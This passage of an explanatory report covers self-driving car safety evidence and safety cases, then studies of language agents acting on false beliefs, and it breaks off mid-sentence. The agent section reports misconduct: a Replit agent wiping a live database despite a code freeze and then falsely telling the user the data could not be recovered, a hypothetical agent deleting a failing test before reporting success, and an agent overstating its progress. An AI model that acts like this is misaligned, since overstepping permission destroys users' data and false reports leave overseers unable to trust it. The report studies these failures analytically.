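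An amendment changed the crash reporting rules for companies in mid-June 2025. They now have five days instead of one to report the more serious crashes. They must report minor crashes of automated vehicles only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. For driver assistance, they no longer have to report a crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. The number of reports can therefore fall after June 2025 without any change in safety, and Waymo (2025) had to account for the new rules when it updated its public crash data that September.

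The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. The reports therefore provide only counts, and anyone calculating a rate per mile has to rely on the companies for the mileage.

Crash reports also contain little information about beliefs. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched California's crash reports from earlier years with the state's disengagement reports and found 41 disengagements connected with a crash. It attributed none of them to perception, hardware or software, although perception accounts for 17% to 40% of disengagements in general. One likely reason is that test drivers catch many perception errors before they lead to a crash, so most of the remaining crashes begin with someone else's driving. But the study had to rely solely on the companies' accounts and devise its own categories.

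### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so its crash rates can be compared with those of human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, which covers driving up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crash data from the federal reports and built the human benchmark from police reports and state mileage data for the same cities and types of road.

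The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and those with cyclists and motorcyclists were 82% less frequent. None of the 11 crash types showed a statistically significant increase, though a small increase in the rarer types would not have been detectable.

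The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but all its authors worked for Waymo. Outsiders can check the crashes against the federal reports, but they cannot check the mileage this way. The result also depends on the choice of benchmark. Human drivers fail to report many minor crashes to the police, so comparisons of crashes that cause an injury or deploy an airbag are more reliable than comparisons of all crashes.

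Insurance claims offer a partly separate check. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), a study from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, found that over 25.3 million miles Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than recent models with modern safety equipment. The comparison with recent models matters because part of any robotaxi's advantage over the average car comes from being new.

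Together these results are good evidence that Waymo's cars were much less likely than human-driven ones to be in an injury crash on the streets where they operated. The results don't cover the closed freeway lanes described in the previous section, because Waymo began carrying the public on freeways only in November 2025.

### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

Tesla makes similar claims for FSD, its supervised driving system. Its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using FSD ten times safer than a human-driven car, and Elon Musk used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes. Reuters questioned the figures in an investigation in May 2026. On 16 June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA asking it to examine them (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

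The letter's first objection is that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal data on crashes after which a vehicle needed towing. The second group is larger and includes many milder crashes. Imagine that ordinary cars have 100 tow-away crashes over some distance and that an airbag deploys in 40 of them. A Tesla fleet with 15 airbag crashes over the same distance would seem to have 85% fewer crashes. Compared like with like, it would have 15 instead of 40, or 62.5% fewer. (The 40 is invented, so this shows the direction of the error and not its size.)

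Tesla also compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older on average. It counted a crash only if FSD was on at impact or within the five seconds before it, whereas the federal order uses 30 seconds. Both windows cover most last-moment takeovers. But suppose a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and stops on a freeway, the driver switches FSD off, and a lorry hits the car ten seconds later. That crash counts under the federal rule but not under Tesla's. However, a long window also includes crashes that had nothing to do with the system.

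Tesla's crash data can also have gaps because the company collects it automatically over the mobile network. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor reception or damage to a car's communication equipment can affect the data it captures, and the worst crashes are the most likely to cause such damage.

The senators are critics of Tesla and rely largely on Reuters and Koopman, but whether the objections about airbags, vehicle age and the time window are valid depends on Tesla's published method. The objections show that Tesla's figures can't establish how much safer FSD is than human driving, or whether it is safer at all, but they don't show that it is more dangerous. NHTSA can't settle the question from its own crash reports either, because they lack mileage and Tesla redacts many details as confidential.

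Even after all these corrections, FSD's crash rate would differ in kind from Waymo's because it measures the software and an attentive human together. When the software misses an object and the driver catches it in time, no crash is counted, so the software looks safer than it would without the driver.

### How many miles without a death

Deaths are so rare that even a perfect record proves little for a long time. If deaths occur independently at a rate $r$ per mile, the probability of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

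$$r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. With no events in $n$ miles, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied this to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it does better, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, and so has some deaths, showing that it is safer takes about 5 billion miles.

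Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in 2026. Even with no deaths over that distance, we could only conclude that its death rate was below 1.5 per 100 million miles, a limit higher than the human average. But The Frisc reports that a Waymo car was involved in a six-car pile-up that killed a man in San Francisco in January 2025. The human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one whether or not the Waymo car caused it.

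The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant. A software update can change it, which makes the earlier miles weaker evidence about the present system. Less severe crashes are more useful here because they happen more often, which is why the Waymo comparisons could produce firm results after 57 million miles. Using these crashes to predict deaths assumes that whatever prevents ordinary injuries also prevents fatal ones.

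### A good average with a repeated error

A fleet can crash far less often than human drivers and still make the same mistake every time a certain situation arises. Suppose human drivers would have 300 injury crashes over 100 million miles and a robotaxi fleet has 60, which is 80% fewer. Three of the 60 happen because the software wrongly predicts that a badly towed vehicle will swing back into line. Fixing that fault would raise the reduction from 80% to 81%. With 60 crashes, the confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 74% to 85%, so nobody could detect the fault or confirm the fix from the total.

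Now suppose the fleet met only 12 such vehicles in those 100 million miles and hit three of them. The crash rate per mile from this fault is negligible, but a one-in-four chance of a collision at each encounter is alarming for a tow truck driver.

Some repeated errors do not appear in crash counts. The Waymo cars cited for passing stopped school buses hit nobody, so those errors did not affect the company's crash rate.

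A better denominator for a specific belief is the number of times the relevant situation came up. The rule of three works here too, and reaching a useful bound takes far less driving. If a fleet has stopped correctly for 3,000 school buses in a row, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate for such buses is below one in 1,000. This holds only if the 3,000 stops are reasonably independent and resemble future ones. If most took place at the same few bus stops in daylight, they are weak evidence of how the fleet will behave on a dark road in the rain.

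Companies could use their logs to count how many school buses, tow trucks and coned-off lanes their cars have encountered, but neither the federal order nor California's new rules require them to report those counts.

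## Safety cases for perception that sometimes fails

Developers can't rely on crash statistics to decide whether a new vehicle is safe enough to release, because it will drive most of its miles after release. Popov and colleagues put the accident rate of an average human driver in Germany at about one per 100,000 hours. They argue that to show a vehicle does better, a developer needs grounds for confidence before observing much safe driving.

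Developers set out those grounds in a safety case. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) uses the usual definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops for people in the road at up to 50 km/h". The evidence might be test results or driving logs, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Test reports alone, even 10,000 of them, are therefore not a safety case, as *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) also points out. If all the tests took place on dry roads, the developer has to explain what they show about wet ones, and a reviewer can then disagree with the explanation.

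### One claim taken apart

A developer might claim that a perception failure will never cause the vehicle to hit a pedestrian. No amount of testing could prove this, so the developer first has to restate it as a rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer accepts one such collision per 100 million miles, and that once every 1,000 miles a car meets a pedestrian it would hit if it did nothing. The car then has 100,000 of these encounters in 100 million miles, and perception may fail in only one of them.

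The developer can support that rate with six smaller claims.

| Subject | Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | The car drives only on lit streets, at up to 50 km/h, and notices when fog or rain is too heavy | Tests in worsening weather |
| Detection by distance | It detects people at 40 metres | Detection rates for each distance, including for people who are crouching or pushing a bicycle |
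| Duration of misses | It does not overlook anyone for longer than 1.2 seconds | The lengths of gaps in recorded tracks |
| Independence of sensors | The camera and the lidar rarely miss the same person | Counts of joint misses, and staged tests in poor conditions |
| Planner response | The car brakes in time when a detection is late or doubtful | Simulations with inserted errors |
| Monitoring | The company finds out if any of these claims stops being true | Fleet data, with a limit set in advance |

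The claims depend on each other. At 50 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 23 metres to stop. If someone steps out 40 metres ahead, the car has 17 metres to spare, so it can fail to detect them for up to 1.2 seconds and still stop in time. Raising the speed limit in the first row to 60 km/h would lengthen the stopping distance to about 31 metres and cut that time to about half a second, so a record of gaps in detection that was good enough at 50 km/h would no longer support the safety case.

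A limit of 1.2 seconds may be hard to meet. In Popov and colleagues' model, a hazard that the car overlooks at low speed on open road stays overlooked for 1.6 seconds on average. If the durations follow an exponential distribution, 47% of them exceed 1.2 seconds. The average covers all hazards that require braking, not just pedestrians, but it suggests that the developer can't assume misses are short and would have to make them rare instead.

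### Two sensors and one chance in a million

Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters (0.001 × 0.001). That is ten times better than the one in 100,000 the developer needs.

Some causes affect both sensors, though. Spray from a lorry can cover both, and a van can hide a person from both. The networks that process their data may also have learned from the same recordings, with hardly any people lying down. If a share $\beta$ of each sensor's misses has a common cause, and each sensor misses with probability $p$, the chance that both miss is approximately

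$$P(\text{both}) = \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2$$

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both sensors miss | Expected collisions in 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 5.1 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 10 |

If one miss in 20 has a common cause, the joint failure rate is about 50 times higher, which is five times the developer's target. To meet the target, the developer has to keep the share of misses with a common cause below about 0.9%.

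The sensors don't even need to fail from the same cause. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in heavy rain, where each sensor misses 5% of people, and that the misses are independent of each other in rain and in dry weather alike. Each sensor can still average one miss in 1,000 if it misses about one in 2,000 in the dry. But both now miss the same person in one encounter out of 40,000, because both are at their worst at the same time. In general,

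$$P(\text{both}) = \bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(p_1, p_2)$$

where $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average miss rates and the covariance measures how far the two rates rise and fall together across conditions. It can also be negative. A camera that struggles in the dark and a lidar that struggles in spray can do better together than independence would predict, which is the real case for using different kinds of sensor.

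All this assumes that the car brakes when only one sensor detects someone. If the software requires both sensors to agree, it misses about two people in 1,000, more than either sensor would miss alone. But if the software accepts a single sensor's detection, the car also reacts to false detections from either one.

Assuming that two sensors fail independently appeals to developers because it greatly reduces testing. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a miss are enough to show with 95% confidence that one sensor misses fewer than one person in 1,000. Showing directly that both sensors miss fewer than one in 100,000 takes 300,000 encounters without a joint miss, or 300 million miles of driving if there is one encounter every 1,000 miles. The shorter test is also unlikely to reveal that the sensors fail together. If each sensor missed one person in 1,000 and 5% of those misses had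 a common cause, 3,000 encounters would include a joint miss only about 14% of the time.

A developer can collect the evidence more cheaply from ordinary city driving, because every person the car passes tests the sensors, even those in no danger. At five people per mile, 300,000 passes take 60,000 miles. But someone walking along a pavement is probably easier to detect than someone stepping out from behind a van, so the developer still needs staged tests of the hard cases.

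### What the standards require

The older automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), it defines a safety case as an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence shows they are satisfied. But many perception errors involve no malfunction. For example, a lidar can measure the travel time of its pulse correctly and still place a point behind a shop window.

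ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, or when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer then has to reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. Koopman uses the Cruise crash to show why this matters, since the consultants who analysed it found no hardware or software failure.

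UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case itself. It lists many topics that the case must address and requires an assessment by someone independent of the case's writers. It sets no pass mark for detection and doesn't prescribe particular road tests. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with set limits, each tied to a claim in the case. If a measurement crosses its limit, the claim is in doubt even if no one has been hurt.

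ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the same thinking to machine learning in road vehicles. Engineers can compare a conventional program's code with its specification, but nobody can write down exactly what makes an image show a pedestrian. The training examples largely define that instead, so the document treats the choice and quality of data as part of the safety argument. That argument would be a natural place to record that a dataset contains few people lying down. The document is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard.

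None of these documents sets an acceptable miss rate, so a developer can follow all of them and still choose a rate that other people would reject.

### What Waymo and Aurora have published

*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI*, a 2025 review of development methods, summarises Waymo's approach to safety as layered, credible and dynamic. Waymo defines hazards and acceptance criteria for each layer, separately examines whether the argument and evidence are credible, and keeps reassessing both after release. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company says it checks during testing and deployment whether the cars still meet the metrics on which it based its approval.

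Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published a safety case framework in 2021. Its main claim is that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle drives proficiently, it stays safe when something fails, the company keeps improving it, it withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy.

Both companies have published the structure of their safety cases but not most of the content. An outsider can't look up how often a Waymo car may miss a pedestrian at 40 metres, what share of misses its cameras and lidars have in common, or which doubts reviewers recorded before approving a release. The companies have understandable reasons for withholding this, including competition and lawsuits. But the result of the calculation above depends heavily on one undisclosed number, the common-cause share. The invented developer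 easily meets its target at 0.1% and fails badly at 5%, and its published claim would read the same in both cases.

Waymo's crash record is stronger public evidence of safety than its framework, but the record exists only because the cars have already driven tens of millions of miles. A company about to start has no comparable record.

### Legal requirements

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one of the two parallel texts is binding on the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, while the other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt or ignore. The binding text counts as adopted at the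 end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object, according to the treaty notification (United Nations, 2026).

According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), both texts rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after release than on pass/fail tests. The general standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft template sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The template includes sentences such as "the driving behaviour of the [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision".

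Much therefore depends on the authority that reviews the safety case, which has to ask for evidence of independence if a manufacturer multiplies two miss rates together. The method for checking safety cases is unfinished. In October 2026 the European Commission listed testing a case's suitability and generating evidence among the points that need more work, according to a document summary on GlobalAutoRegs. A proposed amendment from June would address one weakness by requiring manufacturers to document the limitations of every simulation tool they use (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the changes).

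The EU already had its own rules in Regulation 2022/1426, which sets performance requirements and tests and also requires manufacturers to show, through documentation, that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN regulation to its approval system soon after adoption.

In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that hold automated vehicles to at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations. It also makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, for companies to withhold safety information or give false information. This matters because a safety case depends on the developer's candour. Under a separate, non-binding code of practice, companies that run trials should write a safety case and publish a short version.

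The United States had no federal requirement for a safety case in mid-2026. Its brake standard covers how quickly a vehicle stops once the brakes are on, but not whether the system brakes at the right moment, which NHTSA calls "an independent question", according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). NHTSA also withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles that June.

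A bill before Congress, the U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would change this by barring manufacturers from selling an automated vehicle without a safety case covering its sensors, redundancies, operating domain and ability to respond to pedestrians and school buses. The manufacturer would choose its own acceptance criteria and give NHTSA the case only on request. The car-safety campaigner Brooks (2026) told a House committee in January that an earlier draft allowed commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". That criticism still applies to the bill as introduced, since it does not require NHTSA to read a case before the cars go on sale. In July, the administration was also working on its own requirements for how automated vehicles behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*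 (2026).

### How a safety case can mislead

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find reasons to think so. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work on its safety case. The contractor had left many hazards open or unclassified, and the independent adviser had not properly checked the contractor's work.

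*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which proposes the method for advanced AI models, acknowledges the criticism that safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write or review. The developer also chooses the evidence. If a company tests its detector on ten image datasets and reports only the best three results, each reported figure can be accurate, but together they will overstate how well the detector performs.

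One response is to write the doubts into the case. *Risk Management Core* (2023) describes a separate "confidence argument" for recording what is uncertain about the main one. In the pedestrian example, engineers might record there that the 0.9% limit on common causes rests on staged tests in two kinds of rain, and that nobody has run tests in snow. The standard notation for drawing safety cases also has a symbol for a line of argument that nobody has developed yet. Once the design is fixed, engineers are under more pressure to reword a weak claim than to change the car. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes building the argument along with the design, when a weak claim can still lead to changes in the car.

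Recorded doubts only help if someone acts on them, as the Nimrod's open hazards show. Safety performance indicators are harder to ignore. Suppose a developer claims that its cars lose track of a nearby pedestrian for over a second in fewer than one in 10,000 passes. A fleet that passes a million pedestrians a week should record fewer than 100 such losses in that time. If it records 150, the claim is almost certainly false, and the company learns this before anyone is hurt.

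An indicator can only measure what the company can observe. When a track breaks off and resumes, the log shows a gap, but it has no entry for a person the car never detected. To find those misses, engineers have to reprocess the recordings with a slower, better detector or compare one sensor with another, and the count will still omit people whom every method misses.

An independent assessor can check the developer's choice of evidence if the assessor can ask for the seven collections of images that the company left out. An assessor who sees only the finished document can check little beyond its logic. The assessor also needs to be free to reject the safety case, which is difficult for a firm that the developer pays.

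Unknown hazards are the hardest problem, because a safety case contains no claim, indicator or recorded doubt about a hazard that nobody has thought of. According to Koopman, Cruise's staff used terms such as "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have tracked the woman whom another vehicle threw into its path. They might have said the same to a reviewer who raised that scenario a month earlier.

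### Which recorded failures it would have caught

In hindsight, almost any failure looks like something the safety case should have covered, so a fairer test is whether a reviewer would have found the problem by examining the ordinary claims about pedestrians.

A safety case would probably have exposed two faults in the Uber test vehicle that struck a woman in Tempe. The claim about detection would have passed, since the system tracked her for more than five seconds before the crash. But to show that the planner brakes in time after a late detection, the developer would have had to account for the second in which the software suppressed braking. Listing how pedestrians behave in the operating domain would have exposed the other fault, which was that the software could not predict that people would cross away from crosswalks, as they do every day.

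In the San Francisco crash, the claim about the duration of misses covers the car losing track of a person beside it, but a routine claim is less likely to cover the dragging. To cover that, someone would have had to ask how the car identifies what it has hit when the person is too close for the lidar to detect properly. Koopman adds that a car that moves after a crash must also tolerate errors in its map, because such errors are inevitable. Cruise could estimate how often the fault might cause another serious collision only after the first collision had revealed it.

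The Tesla crashes in glare and dust concern the claim in the first row of the table, that the system detects when it can no longer see well enough. This is an obvious claim to test, but the UN rules would not have required Tesla to make it, because they exclude driver-assistance systems.

A software release introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, so a safety case for the previous version would not have revealed it. The SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case for each version, but an engineer updating the case would still have had to notice that the new prediction method affected an older rule about blocking other vehicles. Monitoring was more effective, since Waymo found the first known incident itself, but NHTSA is still examining whether the repair worked.

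The freeway closures show that safety depends heavily on what a company does after an indicator passes its limit. By the end of May 2026, Waymo's cars had exceeded any reasonable limit on entering closed lanes. The company later returned to freeways with new software, but the cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. To justify that return, the safety case needed evidence that the new software could recognise unfamiliar layouts of cones, and a few weeks without such an entry could not have provided it.

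## Experiments and incidents with language agents that act on false beliefs

A language agent, such as a coding assistant or a model that operates a web browser, gets most of its information about the world as text. It reads command output, web pages, files, and a record of its own earlier steps. The invented cases below show four things it can be wrong about.

| The belief concerns | What the agent holds | What is the case | What the agent does |
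|---|---|---|---|
| The state of files, pages or tools | The tests passed | The tests never ran | Merges the code |
| What it has already done | It sent the invoice | The invoice is still a draft | Marks the job as finished |
| What the user allowed | It may delete old backups | The user said old logs | Deletes the backups |
| Whether the setting is real | The website is a practice copy | The website is live | Submits a made-up form |

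A wrong answer need not involve a false belief of this kind. A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a treaty may do nothing afterwards that depends on the year. An agent can also plan badly despite having true beliefs, or lie by saying something it does not believe. Its words alone are rarely enough to tell a lie from a false belief, but its actions may help. For example, an agent that reports passing tests and then builds on the broken code probably believed that the code worked. It is unlikely to have believed this if it deleted a failing test before making the report.

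### Two losses of data in July 2025

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin spent several days building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects, and posted about it as he went. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. When Lemkin asked why, the agent wrote that it had panicked when it saw empty query results. It also told him that he could not get the data back, but he tried the rollback anyway and recovered it.

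The statement about the rollback was false, and anyone who relied on it would have given up on recoverable records. The explanation for the deletion is weaker evidence of what the agent believed, because the agent wrote it afterwards in reply to an accusing question, and a language model can produce a plausible story about panic whatever happened earlier. The agent also acknowledged in that account that it had lacked permission. If that is accurate, it held no false belief about what Lemkin allowed and overrode the restriction anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, a safeguard that helps regardless of what the agent believes.

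The same month, the product manager Anuraag Gupta lost files to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. He had asked it to move some coding experiments into a new folder. According to his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Moving a file to a folder that does not exist can rename the file instead, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before it.

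The agent's commands show that it falsely believed the folder existed, because moving files into a folder makes sense only if the folder exists. Listing the directory would have exposed the mistake in about a second. If losing the files is 10,000 times as bad as spending that second, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the folder is missing exceeds 0.01%. Gupta concluded that the agent should read back the result after every change.

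### Freezing an agent just before a mistake

Incidents like these are hard to reproduce because an agent that starts the same task again may take a different path. To get around this, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, saved individual decision points from agents' runs. They ran agents on tasks from six existing test environments, including office software, shopping sites and code repositories, and looked for steps where the context contained a trap but also enough information to avoid it. They saved the full context at each of these steps so that any other model could be given the same text and choose the next action.

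They count an action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the agent's earlier actions, or what the agent can currently observe, as when it clicks a button that isn't on the page. All hallucinated actions are wrong, but wrong actions also include ordinary errors, such as picking the wrong menu because the agent doesn't know the software.

In one task, an agent had to tell two colleagues separately that their passwords were invalid. After writing to the first, Mike Chen, it tried to open a conversation with the second, Mark Johnson, but its click command was in the wrong format and the page did not change. The agent assumed the page had changed and sent Johnson's password to Chen.

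The table gives the share of frozen decisions at which two of the tested models hallucinated.

| Trap | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague asks something the agent has no information about | 37% | 32% |
| The page did not change as expected | 21% | 39% |
| The goal is impossible | 46% | 59% |
| The instructions are incomplete or misleading | 20% | 35% |
| The history shows the same action repeated without effect | 33% | 35% |
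| The history contains an error message | 19% | 31% |
| A pop-up appears | 15% | 0% |
| All traps | 29% | 34% |

Impossible goals caused the most trouble for both DeepSeek's chat model and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one kind of trap, an agent needed a list of participants from a colleague, who asked which department had organised the meeting. DeepSeek's model answered "Engineering", although nothing in its context supported this, while Gemini asked the user.

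Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose moments when agents were likely to hallucinate, so these figures don't measure how often agents do so in ordinary work. The scoring is also imprecise. Another language model, o4-mini, judged the actions. It agreed with human judges on 76% of a sample of 160 and recognised 79% of the hallucinated actions. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better on the same tests.

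### Robots told to use absent objects

Language models that plan for robots also make mistakes when given impossible goals. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a household instruction and a written list of the objects in the room, and asked for a formal statement of the goal that a robot's planner could use. They altered 2,574 prompts so that the instruction no longer matched the room. Sometimes they removed one necessary object, and in the most extreme version they replaced the whole room, so that a robot told to put soap in the washing machine had only a table and a plate.

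In that version, GPT-4o's goals included 61% of the absent objects the researchers asked about in the more complex of two simulated homes, compared with 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. More reasoning did not always help, as Gemini 2.5 Flash included 62% of the absent objects with its reasoning mode on and 47% with it off. In the other home, where the instructions spelled out simple movements, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash included no absent objects.

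Telling a model about its mistake helped more when the feedback was specific. For Llama 3 8B, general advice reduced the rate in the mismatched rooms from 66% to 59%, and naming the absent objects reduced it to 25%. But a system that can name the absent objects could also remove them from the plan directly.

The researchers' count includes some cases that are harmless or are not false beliefs. When they added "Be sure not to bump into the printer" to one instruction, in a room without a printer, the model added a goal of not touching the printer, which a robot could easily meet. They also counted a model that wrote "bucket" where the list had "pail". This is a naming error, though it could still stop a planner from finding the object.

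In other cases, models described the room correctly but planned badly. Asked to pick up a cat, one model wrote that there was no cat and that the goal was impossible, then set the goal of picking up a pair of trousers. Another set the goal of turning on the shower because there was no washing machine. Counting hallucinated objects would not detect either error. Chakraborty and colleagues examined only the written goals and did not run them on a robot, which might have failed safely when it could not find the object.

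### Losing track of progress

An agent that carries out a plan also has to notice when a step has failed. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with eight current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model controlled a simulated person through 100 household tasks. At every step, the model received a picture and a text description of what was in view, and reported which parts of the task were complete, whether the last action had helped, and how confident it was.

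The simulator occasionally made the person drop an object or stop short of a destination, without returning an error message. In most cases the next picture and description showed what had happened.

All eight models overestimated how much of the task they had completed, by 11 to 22 percentage points late in the task. One model was trying to find and eat bread when the simulator made the simulated person drop it. The model detected an empty hand and reported with 88% confidence that it had made progress, apparently inferring that the bread had been eaten. The bread was uneaten and in view on the floor. In another run, a model ate an aubergine and reported with 96% confidence that it had made progress on eating bread.

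Such errors also affected models' forecasts for the whole task. When a model wrongly reported progress and also revised its forecast, its predicted completion rose by 31 points on average, and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27 points.

Some of the "false progress" comes from a disagreement over what counts as progress. The benchmark gives no credit for opening a cupboard to look for bread, but a model might reasonably call that progress without being wrong about the cupboard or the bread. But for two of the models, about 70% of the false reports involved operations on the wrong object, which plainly reflect false beliefs.

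For judgements of current progress, seven of the eight models still usually gave higher confidence to correct reports than to incorrect ones within the same run. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at about 96% confidence throughout, and its confidence was close to chance at distinguishing correct reports from incorrect ones. Yang and colleagues also reduced every model's miscalibration afterwards by rescaling its confidence based on other tasks.

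### Forecasting success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict an agent's success on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success. The second copy was given either the task alone, part of the work, or the finished code change.

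| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate after a quarter of the work | After half | After three quarters | From the finished change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates in the middle columns fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop does not indicate healthy doubt. The estimates from the finished change were hardly better at separating successes from failures. For a randomly chosen success and failure, GPT-5.2-Codex gave the success the higher estimate 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 62% when the model had seen only the task, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a tidy-looking change makes the model more confident. In one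 case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before starting work because it could not look up an exact name that the change needed. The estimate rose to 82% once a plausible change existed, but the change failed.

Asking the second copy to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates dropped by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so they were no better at distinguishing the two. For the other two models, the estimates dropped more on failures than on successes, but with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

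Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the working model for an estimate after every tool call, on an easier set of tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, the opposite of the trend in the table. This may be because the later study instead asked a second copy of the model and instructed it to watch for signs of confusion, an instruction the working models didn't have.

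Overconfidence can waste a lot of effort. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research problems, describes an agent trying to improve a training method. The agent wrote that its pipeline was "in strong state" when the average score was about 17, against 3,395 for the method it was meant to beat. It made each optimistic forecast after changing the code or starting a job, without first checking a result. When results were poor, such agents tended to blame the settings or the length of training and kept tuning a pipeline that did not work.

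### Whether stated confidence guides decisions

A model's stated confidence helps predict its behaviour only if the model acts on it. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine programming contracts in turn, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. A model should accept whenever its chance of success is above one half. The researchers picked contracts so that each model could complete half of them. The models' decisions were roughly consistent with their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too much work. Some learned from failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon accepted about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even.

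Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, reached a less favourable result with exam questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost $\lambda$ points, and declining to answer scored zero. By the same cost rule that sets a car's threshold for braking, a model should answer only if its confidence $c$ satisfies

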